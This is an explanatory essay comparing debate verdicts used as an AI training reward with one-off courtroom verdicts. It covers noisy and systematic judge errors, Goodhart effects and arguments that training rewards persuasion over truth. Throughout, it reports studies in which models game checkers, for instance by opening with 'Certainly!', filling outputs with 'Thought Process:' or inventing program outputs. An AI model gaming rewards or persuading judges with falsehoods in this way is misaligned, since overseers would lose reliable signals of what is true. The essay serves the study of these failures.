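# Debate verdicts as a training signal compared with one-off trial verdicts

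## How a court uses a verdict and how AI training uses one

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people find hard to check. Two AI systems argue before a judge, the judge decides which one won, and a training procedure uses that decision to change how the systems argue next time. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI. In its announcement of the same name (2018), OpenAI compared the debaters to expert witnesses trying to convince a jury. Debate and a trial are fairly similar up to the decision but have little in common afterwards, because a court uses the decision to settle a dispute between two parties, while training uses it to change the debaters.

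Here, a verdict means the decision on which side has won, and the judge is whoever makes it. In court, this is a judge or a jury. In AI debate, it is a person or a model, usually a weaker model than the ones arguing. The debaters are AI systems, which fill the role of advocates or lawyers in court.

### A trial from the advocate's side

A civil case in an American federal court begins when a plaintiff files a complaint describing a harm and asking for money or another remedy. The two sides exchange evidence, and judges encourage them to settle. If they don't settle, the court schedules a trial, according to the U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*.

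The client determines which side an advocate argues. Under the "cab-rank" rule in England and Wales, as Neale set out in *Statement by Mark Neale, the Director General of the Bar Standards Board*, a self-employed barrister must generally accept a suitable case whatever he or she believes about the client's character or cause. In the United States, conduct rules such as the New Hampshire Judicial Branch's *Rule 1.2. Scope of Representation and Allocation of Authority* provide that representing a client does not mean endorsing the client's views. An advocate can therefore argue for something he or she privately doubts, and this is not considered a defect in the system.

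A trial follows a fixed order, which the Southern District of New York's *The Eight Stages of Trial* describes for jurors. The lawyers make opening statements. The plaintiff calls witnesses and produces evidence, the defendant may do the same, and the plaintiff may bring rebuttal witnesses. Each side can cross-examine the other's witnesses. The lawyers then make closing arguments, the judge instructs the jury on the law, and the jury deliberates and gives its verdict. In a civil case, the plaintiff only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not.

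Once the court has turned the verdict into a final judgment, the judgment binds the parties. According to the civil procedure text at Open Casebook, a party ordinarily gets one chance to litigate a claim and one chance to litigate a particular issue of fact or law. Justice Ginsburg began the Supreme Court's opinion in *Taylor v. Sturgell* (2008), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Non-Party Preclusion*, with the principle that a judgment does not bind someone who was never a party to the case, though the principle has several exceptions.

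The advocates are not parties either. After the verdict they have the same skills and habits as before, plus whatever they took from the experience. A lawyer who won on a dubious argument may try it again, but may equally credit the win to a sympathetic jury or never see a similar case.

Money is the closest thing in court to the reward in AI training. Under a contingent fee, the lawyer's pay depends on the outcome of the case. The model rules in the American Bar Association's *Client-Lawyer Relationship* forbid such fees for defending a criminal case and for securing a divorce. Where the rules allow a contingent fee, it gives the lawyer a reason to want to win the next case, but the lawyer starts that case unchanged. A whole career of verdicts may have a stronger effect.

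### An episode of training

An episode is one complete debate in training, ending in a verdict and a reward. A recent example comes from Google DeepMind, where Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a language model by debate on competition-style mathematics problems. ("RLAIF" is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, meaning that a model and not a person does the scoring.)

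The model in training is the policy. The word is a technical one for a rule that chooses what to do; here the rule takes a prompt and assigns a probability to every response the model might write. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, the very large set of numbers inside it. In the DeepMind experiment a single policy played both parts. As "Alice" it was the proposer, the debater who offers an answer. As "Bob" it was the critic, the debater who attacks the answer. An episode ran like this:

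1. Playing Alice, the policy receives a problem, reasons in private, and writes a visible solution that ends in a final answer.
2. Playing Bob, the same policy reads the problem and the visible solution, and writes a short critique. The word limit was 50, 100 or 150, depending on the run.
3. A smaller model acts as judge. It reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether Alice wins. The researchers draw this decision eight times, since the model's output varies from one draw to the next.
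4. Alice's reward is the share of the eight votes that went to Alice, and Bob's reward is the remainder. With six votes of eight for Alice, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that well-rewarded responses become more probable and poorly rewarded ones less so.
6. The next episode begins, with a slightly different policy.

The reward is a number that training is designed to increase, not a prize the model receives. It affects the model only through step 5.

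That step works by comparison. At a randomly chosen turn in the debate, Kenton and colleagues had the policy write several alternative responses from the same starting point and carried each one through to a verdict. Suppose four alternative solutions to one problem earn 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, an average of 0.5. DeepMind's algorithm is proprietary, but in the textbook version of the method each response y to a prompt x contributes a change in the weights proportional to

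(r − r̄) · ∇ log π(y | x)

where r is the response's reward, r̄ is the average reward of the group, and π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to that response. The last factor is the direction in which to move the weights to make y more likely. The solution that earned 0.75 therefore becomes more probable, the one that earned 0.25 becomes less probable, and the middle two contribute nothing. The update strengthens whatever set the best-scoring solution apart from the worst. That might be sounder algebra, or it might be a more confident tone. The reward is a count of votes, with nothing in it to separate the two.

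Kenton and colleagues used an answer key to measure how the debate runs were going, but deliberately kept it out of the reward because debate is meant for questions that have no answer key. With a key, one could simply train on that. Apart from the judge's votes, only length and format affected the reward. A critique over the word limit lost reward in proportion to the excess, and a response that broke the required format for private reasoning got −1 instead of the reward from its votes.

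Self-play, in which copies of one model argue both sides, has no close parallel in court, where opposing parties cannot share a lawyer. Roughly half of each batch of episodes trained the policy as Alice and half trained it as Bob, so as the proposer improved, it faced an improving critic. Irving and colleagues wanted debaters of matched strength because a much stronger debater might get away with lies that its opponent cannot refute. Using the same weights for both is the easy way to match them.

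A frozen judge is a judge model whose weights stay fixed while the debaters change. The judge in the DeepMind runs could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it. This was deliberate, because the experiment was meant to resemble people supervising systems more capable than themselves. While a jury decides one case, a frozen judge decides every debate in the run, with the same strengths and blind spots each time. Even a small run, with 512 debates per update and 100 updates, produces more than 50,000 verdicts.

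### The 2018 proposal

The original game is slightly more symmetrical than DeepMind's version. In this zero-sum game, both debaters see a question, each gives an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the winner under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge, who could never have surveyed every destination, only has to decide a small question about passports. Irving and colleagues hoped that honesty would be the best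 strategy in such a game, on the assumption that lies are harder to defend than to refute.

OpenAI's announcement described debate as "a way to get a training signal for complex goals". "AI Safety via Debate" calls alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to act on human goals, "a training-time problem", because a system's behaviour is hard to repair after training has shaped it. According to the paper, once training is over, the procedure can stop as soon as the debaters have stated their answers. A user who asked about vacations would get a destination, with no opponent or judge involved. Even during training, people would not need to judge every debate. Because human time is expensive, the paper suggests training a second model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates.

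The paper's one machine experiment trained no debaters. Two players revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier that acted as judge, and a search procedure chose their moves. The judge was trained beforehand and then kept fixed. The authors argued that training the judge and debaters together would have been a bad test, because it would assume that someone already knew the truth during the game.

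They also noted that, unlike lawyers in court, their debaters choose what to argue and may even give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Not all later designs have kept this feature. Kenton and colleagues do not formally assign sides, but Bob earns reward only when the judge votes against Alice's solution. When Alice is right, Bob therefore has an incentive to argue for a falsehood, like a lawyer with a bad case.

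### Debate with a finished model

Debate verdicts can be used as a reward in AI training, but even people who work on AI safety often mistake debate for a way of answering single questions, in which two chatbots argue and someone reads the transcript and decides. The mistake is understandable given the published research. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* observes that existing public experiments mostly test whether a debate helps a judge reach better verdicts, and that few use the verdicts as a reward.

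Two studies from October 2026 are typical of debate between models that are no longer being trained. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5 argue assigned sides of factual questions about science and technology, with three turns each and at most 100 words a turn. Each human participant read one debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before reading to 57.6% after. It did not rise under consultancy, a comparison condition in which one model argues to the judge with no opponent. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, used detective stories. One debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the person they thought was guilty. A correct verdict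 earned the reader an extra fifty cents but did not reward the debaters or change their weights.

These are trials, near enough. The sides are assigned, the verdict settles one question, and the advocates walk away unchanged.

Such experiments still bear on training because they test the judgments that training would depend on, and Liu and colleagues give this as a reason for running theirs. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) treats the verdict as a reward label from the start. It examines whether a weak judge labels a stronger model's answer better with debate than from the answer alone.

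The natural measure of debate with a finished model is judge accuracy, how often the verdict is right, while in training it is proposal accuracy, how often the proposer's answer is right. Arcadia Alignment makes proposal accuracy its main measure because the eventual user will see only the proposer's answer. Either measure can improve without the other. For example, a critic might pressure the judge into rejecting sound solutions even as the solutions keep getting better.

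A further and more important gap is that an experiment on finished models tests a judge only against the arguments those models produce now. Training applies optimization pressure, meaning it searches for behaviour that scores well. The harder it searches, the further the arguments can move from the ones tested. A judge who does well against today's debaters might also do well against debaters trained on 50,000 of that judge's verdicts, but a one-off experiment can't guarantee it.

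Views differ on whether training on thousands of verdicts pushes debaters toward whatever persuades the judge, true or not. One view is that it does, because the reward measures the judge's approval and a long enough search will find ways to get approval without being right. Another is that a trained opponent prevents this, because it gains by exposing each new way of misleading the judge. A third is that the contrast with the courtroom is exaggerated, because the legal profession also selects for people who win, though more slowly, over a career.

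## What a wrong verdict costs in a trial and in training

A trial exists to produce a verdict. Once the judgment is final, the plaintiff either gets the money or doesn't. Training uses verdicts to produce a model, and developers could delete all 50,000 verdicts when a run ends, because whatever the verdicts contributed is by then in the weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's strategy as first getting good oversight of a model, then using that oversight to improve the model.

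A wrong verdict in court harms a particular person. An innocent defendant goes to prison, or an injured plaintiff gets nothing, and correct verdicts in other cases don't make up for it. Criminal courts also treat a wrongful conviction as worse than a wrongful acquittal. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt leads to fewer wrongful convictions but more wrongful acquittals. The civil standard treats mistakes against either side about equally.

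In training, a wrong verdict adjusts the policy rather than deciding someone's case. If the judge rejects a sound proof, the policy becomes slightly less likely to write similar proofs, and a later correct verdict on such a proof has the opposite effect. A developer can tolerate many of these mistakes if they cancel out, which depends on what causes them.

Random errors are unrelated to what the debater does, while systematic errors reliably follow a particular kind of argument. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines random error more exactly, as error whose probability, given whether the answer is actually right, doesn't depend on the question or the wording of the response. The rate of random error therefore stays constant during training. The rate of systematic error can change, because the model can learn to trigger or avoid the error.

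### Random errors

Suppose, as an illustration, that a right answer should earn a reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0, but each verdict flips with probability p regardless of what the debaters said. A right answer then earns 1 − p on average, and a wrong answer earns p. The gap between them is

(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

If a win is rewarded with 1, a loss with 0, and verdicts are wrong with probability p = 0.2, the right answer receives 0.8 on average and the wrong answer 0.2, so training keeps 60% of the signal it would get from perfect verdicts. At p = 0.5 no signal is left, and above that training favours wrong answers. A court with p = 0.2 would rule against one deserving party in five, and the fact that the right side wins on average would hardly justify those rulings.

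Training can use the average because it draws on many verdicts. With one verdict on each of eight right and eight wrong answers, the observed gap will typically be within about 0.2 of the true 0.6. With 800 of each, it will typically be within about 0.02. The eight votes per debate in the DeepMind experiment reduce random scatter in the same way, but they don't correct a mistake the judge makes all eight times.

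Most research on noisy rewards replaces the judge with an automatic checker, such as an answer key or a set of software tests, and trains a single model with no opponent. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extended the calculation to checkers that make the two kinds of mistake at different rates. The factor becomes

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

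Their equations predict that random errors slow learning but don't change where it ends, as long as J is positive. If J is negative, they predict that the policy gets steadily worse. When they trained a small model to write Python programs, with artificial errors added to the rewards, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how much random error a training run could tolerate. They had a model make several attempts at each of a set of short Python problems. With probability p, they inverted every test result for the whole group of attempts, so that the best attempt was scored as the worst. Inversion reverses the update, so the expected update is 1 − 2p times the clean one, before the training algorithm limits large changes. With clean rewards, Qwen3 8B scored 0.890 on held-out problems.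 Its average score stayed within one percentage point of that at noise rates up to 20%, was two points lower at 30%, and fell substantially at 40%. These estimates are rough. At 20% noise, the 95% interval for the change in score runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Inverting the rewards for individual attempts hurt performance more than inverting them for whole groups. At a 10% noise rate, the best score was 0.864 with individual attempts inverted (from only two runs) and 0.891 with groups inverted, compared with 0.900 with clean rewards. This matters for debate because the judge decides each debate separately, so random mistakes would more likely affect individual debates than whole groups.

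### Systematic errors

Suppose a rhetorical trick fools the judge every time and appears in 1 argument in 1,000. In a court, it would change at most 1 verdict in 1,000, and anyone measuring the court's accuracy would probably miss it.

In training, arguments that use the trick receive more reward than those that don't, so each update makes the trick more common. Suppose each update multiplies its odds by exp(0.05), an increase of about 5%. If the odds start at 1 to 999, the trick will appear in half of all arguments after ln(999)/0.05, or about 138, updates.

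| Updates | Share of arguments using the trick (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 138 | 50% |
| 200 | 96% |

A tester who checked the judge at update 50 would still find the trick in barely one argument in a hundred.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a general rule for this kind of growth. For any fixed property of a response, such as a confident tone, the change in its average level over one update is

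ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

where s is how much of the property a response has, and ω is the response's probability after the update divided by its probability before. In words, a property spreads if the responses that have it are the ones training makes more likely. Evolutionary biologists know this as the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average trait in a population. Random flips add nothing to the covariance on average, because they fall equally on responses with and without the property. A systematic error in favour of the property adds to it at every update.

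The rule also covers properties that cause no errors. If sound solutions tend to be confidently written, confidence can spread even under a perfect judge. Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small model rewarded only for answering arithmetic questions correctly. The questions came with a user's hint, which was sometimes wrong. The covariance closely predicted how the influence of wrong hints on the model's answers changed during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a related framework for identifying which training pressures make unwanted traits more common.

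The figure of 138 updates depends heavily on assuming that the odds grow steadily. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) calls equations of this type an idealized simplification of what standard training algorithms do. In Rad and colleagues' equations, rare behaviour grows much more slowly at first, because the policy seldom produces it and each reinforcement adds little to a tiny probability. While the spread of rewards stays constant in their model, the speed at which the trick spreads is roughly proportional to the square of its share. If growth follows that square, and the speed at the halfway point is the same as before, the trick takes about 5,000 updates to reach half of all arguments. The trick eventually takes over in both models, but a short training run might end long before it does.

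Egashira and colleagues found that some tricks for fooling a checker never replace a model's reasoning. They trained models on sums of long decimals and built faults into the checker. Random errors slowed learning, but the models usually reached about the same accuracy. They then made the checker accept any response containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its solutions with "Certainly!" and otherwise mostly reasoned correctly. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in their survey, *Checking the Checkers*, that its accuracy stopped improving at about 64%, compared with 86% under a clean checker. Once every response in a group earns full reward, none scores above average, so that group's rewards no longer change the model.

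When the rewarded word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. Besides inserting the word, the model learned to write what looked like Python code, followed by a made-up output. The two words had different effects because different behaviour came with them. Rewarding a common phrase that usually accompanied wrong answers made the model worse, while rewarding one that accompanied right answers only stopped it from improving. Rare phrases associated with wrong answers tended to disappear, while those associated with right answers spread. A trick found in 1 argument in 1,000 is therefore more dangerous if it also appears in good arguments.

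A lower error rate did not guarantee a better result either. In another experiment, the checker accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer. Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range, leaving only the answers on one side. The checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but training produced a worse result, apparently because the remaining mistakes all pushed the model in one direction. A court, by contrast, improves if it stops making half of its mistakes and makes no new ones.

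Conversely, a very bad checker can do little lasting harm in training. One version rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first meant nearly all correct answers. Two models still learned, though late. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving, while an OLMo model filled its responses with repetitive English words, which confused the language detector. A court that dismissed every valid claim made in English would be unacceptable from its first day.

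Wrongful rejections are more harmful in debate than when a model trains alone. A model training alone merely misses a reward when its sound solution is rejected, but debate is a zero-sum game, so the same mistake also rewards the critic. If a certain style of critique reliably makes the judge reject sound solutions, training will strengthen that style.

Real judge models have exploitable faults that no one planted. Gupta and Joshi, who reviewed 58 studies, describe a judge model that tended to approve responses opening with phrases typical of careful reasoning. After a policy was trained against this judge, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". They conclude that the damage depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the policy can find an error and repeat it.

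### Errors that depend on the question

Many real mistakes recur every time the same question comes up, as when an answer key is wrong about that question. These mistakes aren't random, so more training on the question doesn't average them away. They also aren't triggered by a trick, and the policy can't make them more frequent because it doesn't choose the questions.

Earlier work had reported that a model could learn mathematics almost as well from wrong answers as from right ones. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) rechecked the answers labelled wrong and threw out 16.4% of them, most of which turned out to be right. Training on the remainder left accuracy on a standard mathematics test 9 points lower than training on correct answers, which was no better than rewarding the model for putting its answer in the required format.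 The wrong answers had come from the model being trained, so the reward often reinforced mistakes the model already tended to make.

They also tried several improved training methods on data with half of the answers wrong, including one method that corrects for random noise. None did much better than the basic method, and the best still scored more than 3 points below training on correct data. Errors that hadn't been added artificially also lowered accuracy. They found and corrected mistakes in 372 of 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Models trained on the uncorrected examples were 5% to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

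A frozen judge in debate probably makes mistakes of this kind. If it misunderstands some part of geometry, it may give wrong verdicts on that subject throughout the run, unless a critic explains the point well enough. The debaters would then learn the judge's misconception without using any trick. The experiments with random errors are a poor guide here, and Plesner and colleagues say theirs don't model persistent blind spots.

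Persistent mistakes don't always do much damage. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines errors already present in a set of software tests that developers use, instead of planting new ones. In one case Gupta and Joshi report, tests like these, which accept some incorrect programs, raised the training reward by about 8 points while accuracy on held-out problems hardly changed. The wrongly accepted programs did not become more common over 800 updates.

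Still, the formula 1 − 2p seems to overestimate how much of the signal judge models preserve. Gupta and Joshi cite one experiment in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. If the mistakes had been random and equally common in both directions, an 81% accurate judge would have preserved 62% of the signal, and the policy should have improved. It got worse, most likely because the mistakes had a pattern.

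Even random errors can do more harm than the formula predicts. With random flips on 40% of questions, one Qwen model still scored 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without noise, but a Llama model collapsed with flips on 30% of questions. Slower learning can also lower the final score if training limits the number of updates or penalizes the model for moving far from its starting point.

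The formula can also underestimate improvement. It predicts none from completely random rewards, but a Qwen model trained on them gained 21 points on the same test, compared with 29 from correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and one suggestion is that Qwen had already seen the test questions. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, so the reported tolerance for noise may be partly specific to Qwen.

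A judge's error rate can change even if the judge stays the same. Gupta and Joshi report that a model judging without an answer key correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. They measured this outside reinforcement learning, but a frozen judge would face the same difficulty as a debater improves during training, so a p of 0.2 at the first update could be well above 0.2 by the hundredth.

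## The case that training on verdicts rewards persuasion over truth

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects human judgment of arguments to fail once an AI system searches hard enough for whatever people approve of. In a comment on *Why I'm excited about Debate* (2021), a forum post by the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, he argued that people's ability to tell good arguments from bad ones developed as persuaders found ways to mislead listeners and listeners became harder to mislead, with the two staying roughly in balance. That ability should therefore withstand about as much effort as human persuaders can put in, but he saw no reason to expect it to withstand much more.

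Yudkowsky's example is a system that writes sentences for a person to rate from 1 to 100 and tries to get the highest rating it can. He thinks it would fail even if it had no hidden goals, planned no further than the current sentence, and never tried to seize the rating button. The system is worth having only if its sentences earn higher ratings than a person's would, so it must search harder than a person does for sentences the rater will score highly. That search eventually finds sentences that get high ratings for bad reasons.

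He doesn't claim to know what those sentences would look like. Someone in the year 1000 could study the blueprint of an air conditioner and still not see why cold air would come out, because it relies on physics that nobody then understood. An argument might work on a human brain in an equally opaque way. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a later list of arguments by Yudkowsky, adds that human raters' errors are regular and predictable. A system that learns to predict ratings accurately therefore also learns which mistakes earn high ratings, and training can make those mistakes more frequent.

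The example has one AI system and no opponent, so it is closer to consultancy than to debate, and adding an opponent may change the outcome. It is still relevant to training with a frozen judge, which doesn't adapt to persuaders the way human listeners adapted to human persuaders over many generations.

### Approval, quality and error

Yudkowsky's argument applies Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in the 1970s, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it to control something.

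Let U be the judge's approval of an argument, V its true quality and D the judge's error, so that U = V + D. Choosing arguments with high U favours both high V and high D. If V and D are independent and normally distributed with an average of zero, the expected quality of an argument that scores u is

E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(D))

If quality and error have equal variance, an argument that scores 3 has an expected quality of 1.5 and an expected error of 1.5. If the variance of the error is ten times that of quality, an argument that scores 11 has an expected quality of only 1.

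This is fairly harmless, because the best-scoring argument is still better than average, and choosing a higher-scoring one still raises expected quality. If all judges' errors behaved this way, training on verdicts would be inefficient but wouldn't make debaters worse.

Yudkowsky worries that the errors are larger in some places than in others. He illustrates this with early web search. Pages that used the word "omelet" many times tended to contain omelet recipes, so counting the word was a reasonable way to rank existing pages. Then spammers learned how the ranking worked and wrote pages that repeated "omelet" to sell Viagra. Hardly any such pages had existed before, so nobody could have found the problem by testing the ranking on the web as it was. The spammers were searching through all the pages they could imagine writing, a much larger set in which the pages with the highest word counts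 were useless.

A calculation shows how this can reverse the effect of selection. Suppose 99 in 100 arguments are of a familiar kind, for which the judge's error has a variance of 1. The other 1 is of a strange kind that the judge reads badly, with an error variance of 24. True quality has a variance of 1 in both groups.

| Judge's score | Chance that the argument is of the strange kind | Expected true quality |
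|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 10% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 47% | 1.4 |
| 6 | 92% | 0.5 |
| 8 | over 99% | 0.3 |

Expected quality rises with score up to about 4. It then falls, because few familiar arguments score higher and most of those that do are strange ones. Above 8, it rises again, but by only 0.04 per point. About one argument in 225 scores 4 or more, and about one in 1,800 scores 8 or more. Picking the highest-scoring of a few hundred arguments would therefore work well in this example, but picking the highest-scoring of several thousand would work much worse.

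### Measuring the pressure

Picking the highest-scoring of n outputs is best-of-n, a cheap stand-in for training. Researchers usually measure its optimization pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the selected outputs have moved from what the model would ordinarily write. It is the average, over the selected outputs, of the logarithm of how much more probable selection made each one. For best-of-n, the standard formula is

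KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula can be derived by ranking all possible outputs by the judge's score, with q as an output's percentile from 0 to 1. Keeping the best of n multiplies the probability of an output at percentile q by n·qⁿ⁻¹. The logarithm of this factor is ln n + (n − 1) ln q, and the average of ln q for the best of n draws is −1/n, so the KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 10 this is 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40, and for n = 1,000 it is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91, so a search a hundred times larger counts as about four times the pressure.

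*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula, which many papers had assumed was exact, is an upper bound. If a model has only two equally likely outputs, the true KL can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69, however large n is. The formula is close to the true KL when every output is so improbable that the n draws rarely repeat, which is usually the case for a 100-word argument but not for a choice between "yes" and "no".

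### Curves that rise and then fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to true quality as this pressure grows. Working at OpenAI, they used models from the GPT-3 family, which are now several generations old. Their judge was a reward model, which is trained on comparisons to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Because human comparisons are expensive, they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's preference labels. They then optimized responses against a small reward model and checked the results with the large one.

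True quality first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL, these curves fitted the results:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here R is the gain in true quality, and α and β depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, which is four times the KL of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after looking at results up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

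They attributed most of the fall to responses unlike any in the small reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the model might keep rewarding length after it had stopped helping. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. A stronger policy didn't make it noticeably worse, although they compared only two sizes. The 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same KL as the 1.2-billion-parameter one. This counts somewhat against the idea that a more capable debater will exploit the same judge's errors sooner.

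However, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could. The experiment also left out human error, because it used one model's preferences as the truth. It measured how a small model fails to copy a large one, so it supports Yudkowsky's claim about human brains only indirectly.

### What later work changed

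Quality often rises and then falls, but not always. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four patterns that can occur when quality changes direction at most once. Quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. The paper compares the rise and subsequent fall to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

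The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons. Tasks with right answers show the pattern too. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then fell as n increased. When the researchers penalized responses that looked atypical, accuracy kept improving with n. The fall therefore seems to depend on letting the search reach unfamiliar responses, as in the calculation above.

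Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much pressure a reward model can take, given the number of comparisons M that it learned from. In their theory, the largest possible gain in quality grows roughly as

√min(KL, ln M)

so once the KL exceeds about ln M, further search gains nothing and may do harm. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles ln M, from 6.4 to 12.6. A developer who wants to apply twice the pressure may therefore need 500 times the data. The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of truth and tried values of n up to 8,192. Peak quality grew with M about as predicted, even when noise had changed a third of the comparisons, though in some noisy runs a plain logarithm fitted equally well.

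The result doesn't apply directly to a judge that is just a language model with instructions, because such a judge has no M. But it points to a problem with frozen judges. The policy learns more about the judge's preferences from each new verdict, but the verdicts don't improve the judge's knowledge of what is true.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) found that the strength of the Goodhart effect depends heavily on how extreme the errors can get. The effect was only weak when the errors were normally distributed. When they followed a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution in which very large values are much more common than under a normal distribution, the measure could even become negatively correlated with the goal.

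Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a similar result for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which many developers add to keep a policy close to its starting point. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty can raise quality without limit. If they are heavy-tailed, some policies get an enormous average reward while being no better than the untrained model. Such a policy almost always behaves normally, but very occasionally produces a response with a huge error in its favour. Because these responses are so rare, the KL stays close to zero and the penalty is tiny. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) similarly concluded that best-of-n is especially open to reward hacking when scores are heavy-tailed, and proposed selecting more cautiously in those cases.

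Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also noted that a bounded reward rules out this kind of failure. A reward based on verdicts is bounded, since a debater can't win more than eight votes out of eight. The bound prevents extremely large errors in the reward, but smaller errors remain, and an argument that reliably fools the judge may be easier to find than a sound proof.

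### An efficient market in arguments

*Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate*, a LessWrong post summarizing a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, raises a similar worry with an analogy from economics. Defenders of debate hope that competition keeps debaters honest, much as it keeps prices down. A debater who passes up the best available argument loses to one who doesn't, just as a seller in an efficient market who charges more than the cost of production loses customers to a cheaper rival.

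The post's next case is a market where customers are wrong about what they want. Suppose everyone expects three times as much enjoyment from a lollipop as it will provide. To put illustrative prices on this, say a lollipop costs 20 cents to make, customers expect 30 cents' worth of enjoyment, and they get 10. Competition drives the price down to 20 cents, and people end up 10 cents worse off each time they buy one. The market is perfectly efficient, and no seller could make more money by correcting the mistake.

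Competition would likewise push debaters to exploit a judge's mistakes. Both debaters would make the arguments most likely to persuade that judge, and a false argument would win if it were more persuasive than the correct reply. With capable enough debaters, according to the post, "any diff between what's true and what's persuasive will be exploited". A footnote adds that this assumes the debaters trained with the biased judge or learned to adapt to whoever was judging.

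The post also suggests that truth may be at a disadvantage when it takes longer to explain. Its example is a popular economic argument whose rebuttal, in the author's view, might take a slim textbook. An opponent can attack any step of a long explanation, and the explanation is only as strong as its weakest step. One commenter defended this disadvantage, arguing that a long argument has more places to go wrong and is less likely to be sound. That is a reasonable rule on average, but a judge who follows it will regularly reject true answers that need long explanations.

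Another commenter expected that very capable debaters could convince a person of a complex claim about as easily as of its opposite, so something other than the truth would decide most debates. A more hopeful commenter suggested rejecting any proposal too complicated for people to follow and asking for simpler ones.

The market analogy shows that competition alone doesn't guarantee truth, but not how often debate would fail. If customers overvalued lollipops by 5%, the market would still serve them well. The post's author accepts that serious mismatches between truth and persuasion might be too rare to matter, but doubts it and doesn't want an alignment proposal to depend on it.

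### Replies to Yudkowsky

Ngo thought he agreed with all of Yudkowsky's argument about ratings and saw it as a reason to work on debate. If people can reliably assess arguments only up to some level of complexity, debate might raise that level. Ngo accepted that debate would still fail eventually, but hoped researchers could first use it to find a better way of aligning AI systems. He had no strong intuition about whether that hope was justified. On this view, the value of debate depends on whether it raises the limit of human judgment faster than training pushes the debaters past it, which is a question for experiments.

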